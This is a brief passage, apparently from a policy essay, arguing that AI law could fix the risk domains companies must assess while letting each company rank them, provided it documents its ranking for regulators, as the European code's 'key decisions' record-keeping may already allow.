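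The law can list the domains that every company must assess and still let each company rank them, as long as the company has to show a regulator how it arrived at its ranking. The European code may already allow this. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and provide them to the AI Office on request, and the choice of which risk to test first could reasonably count as one.
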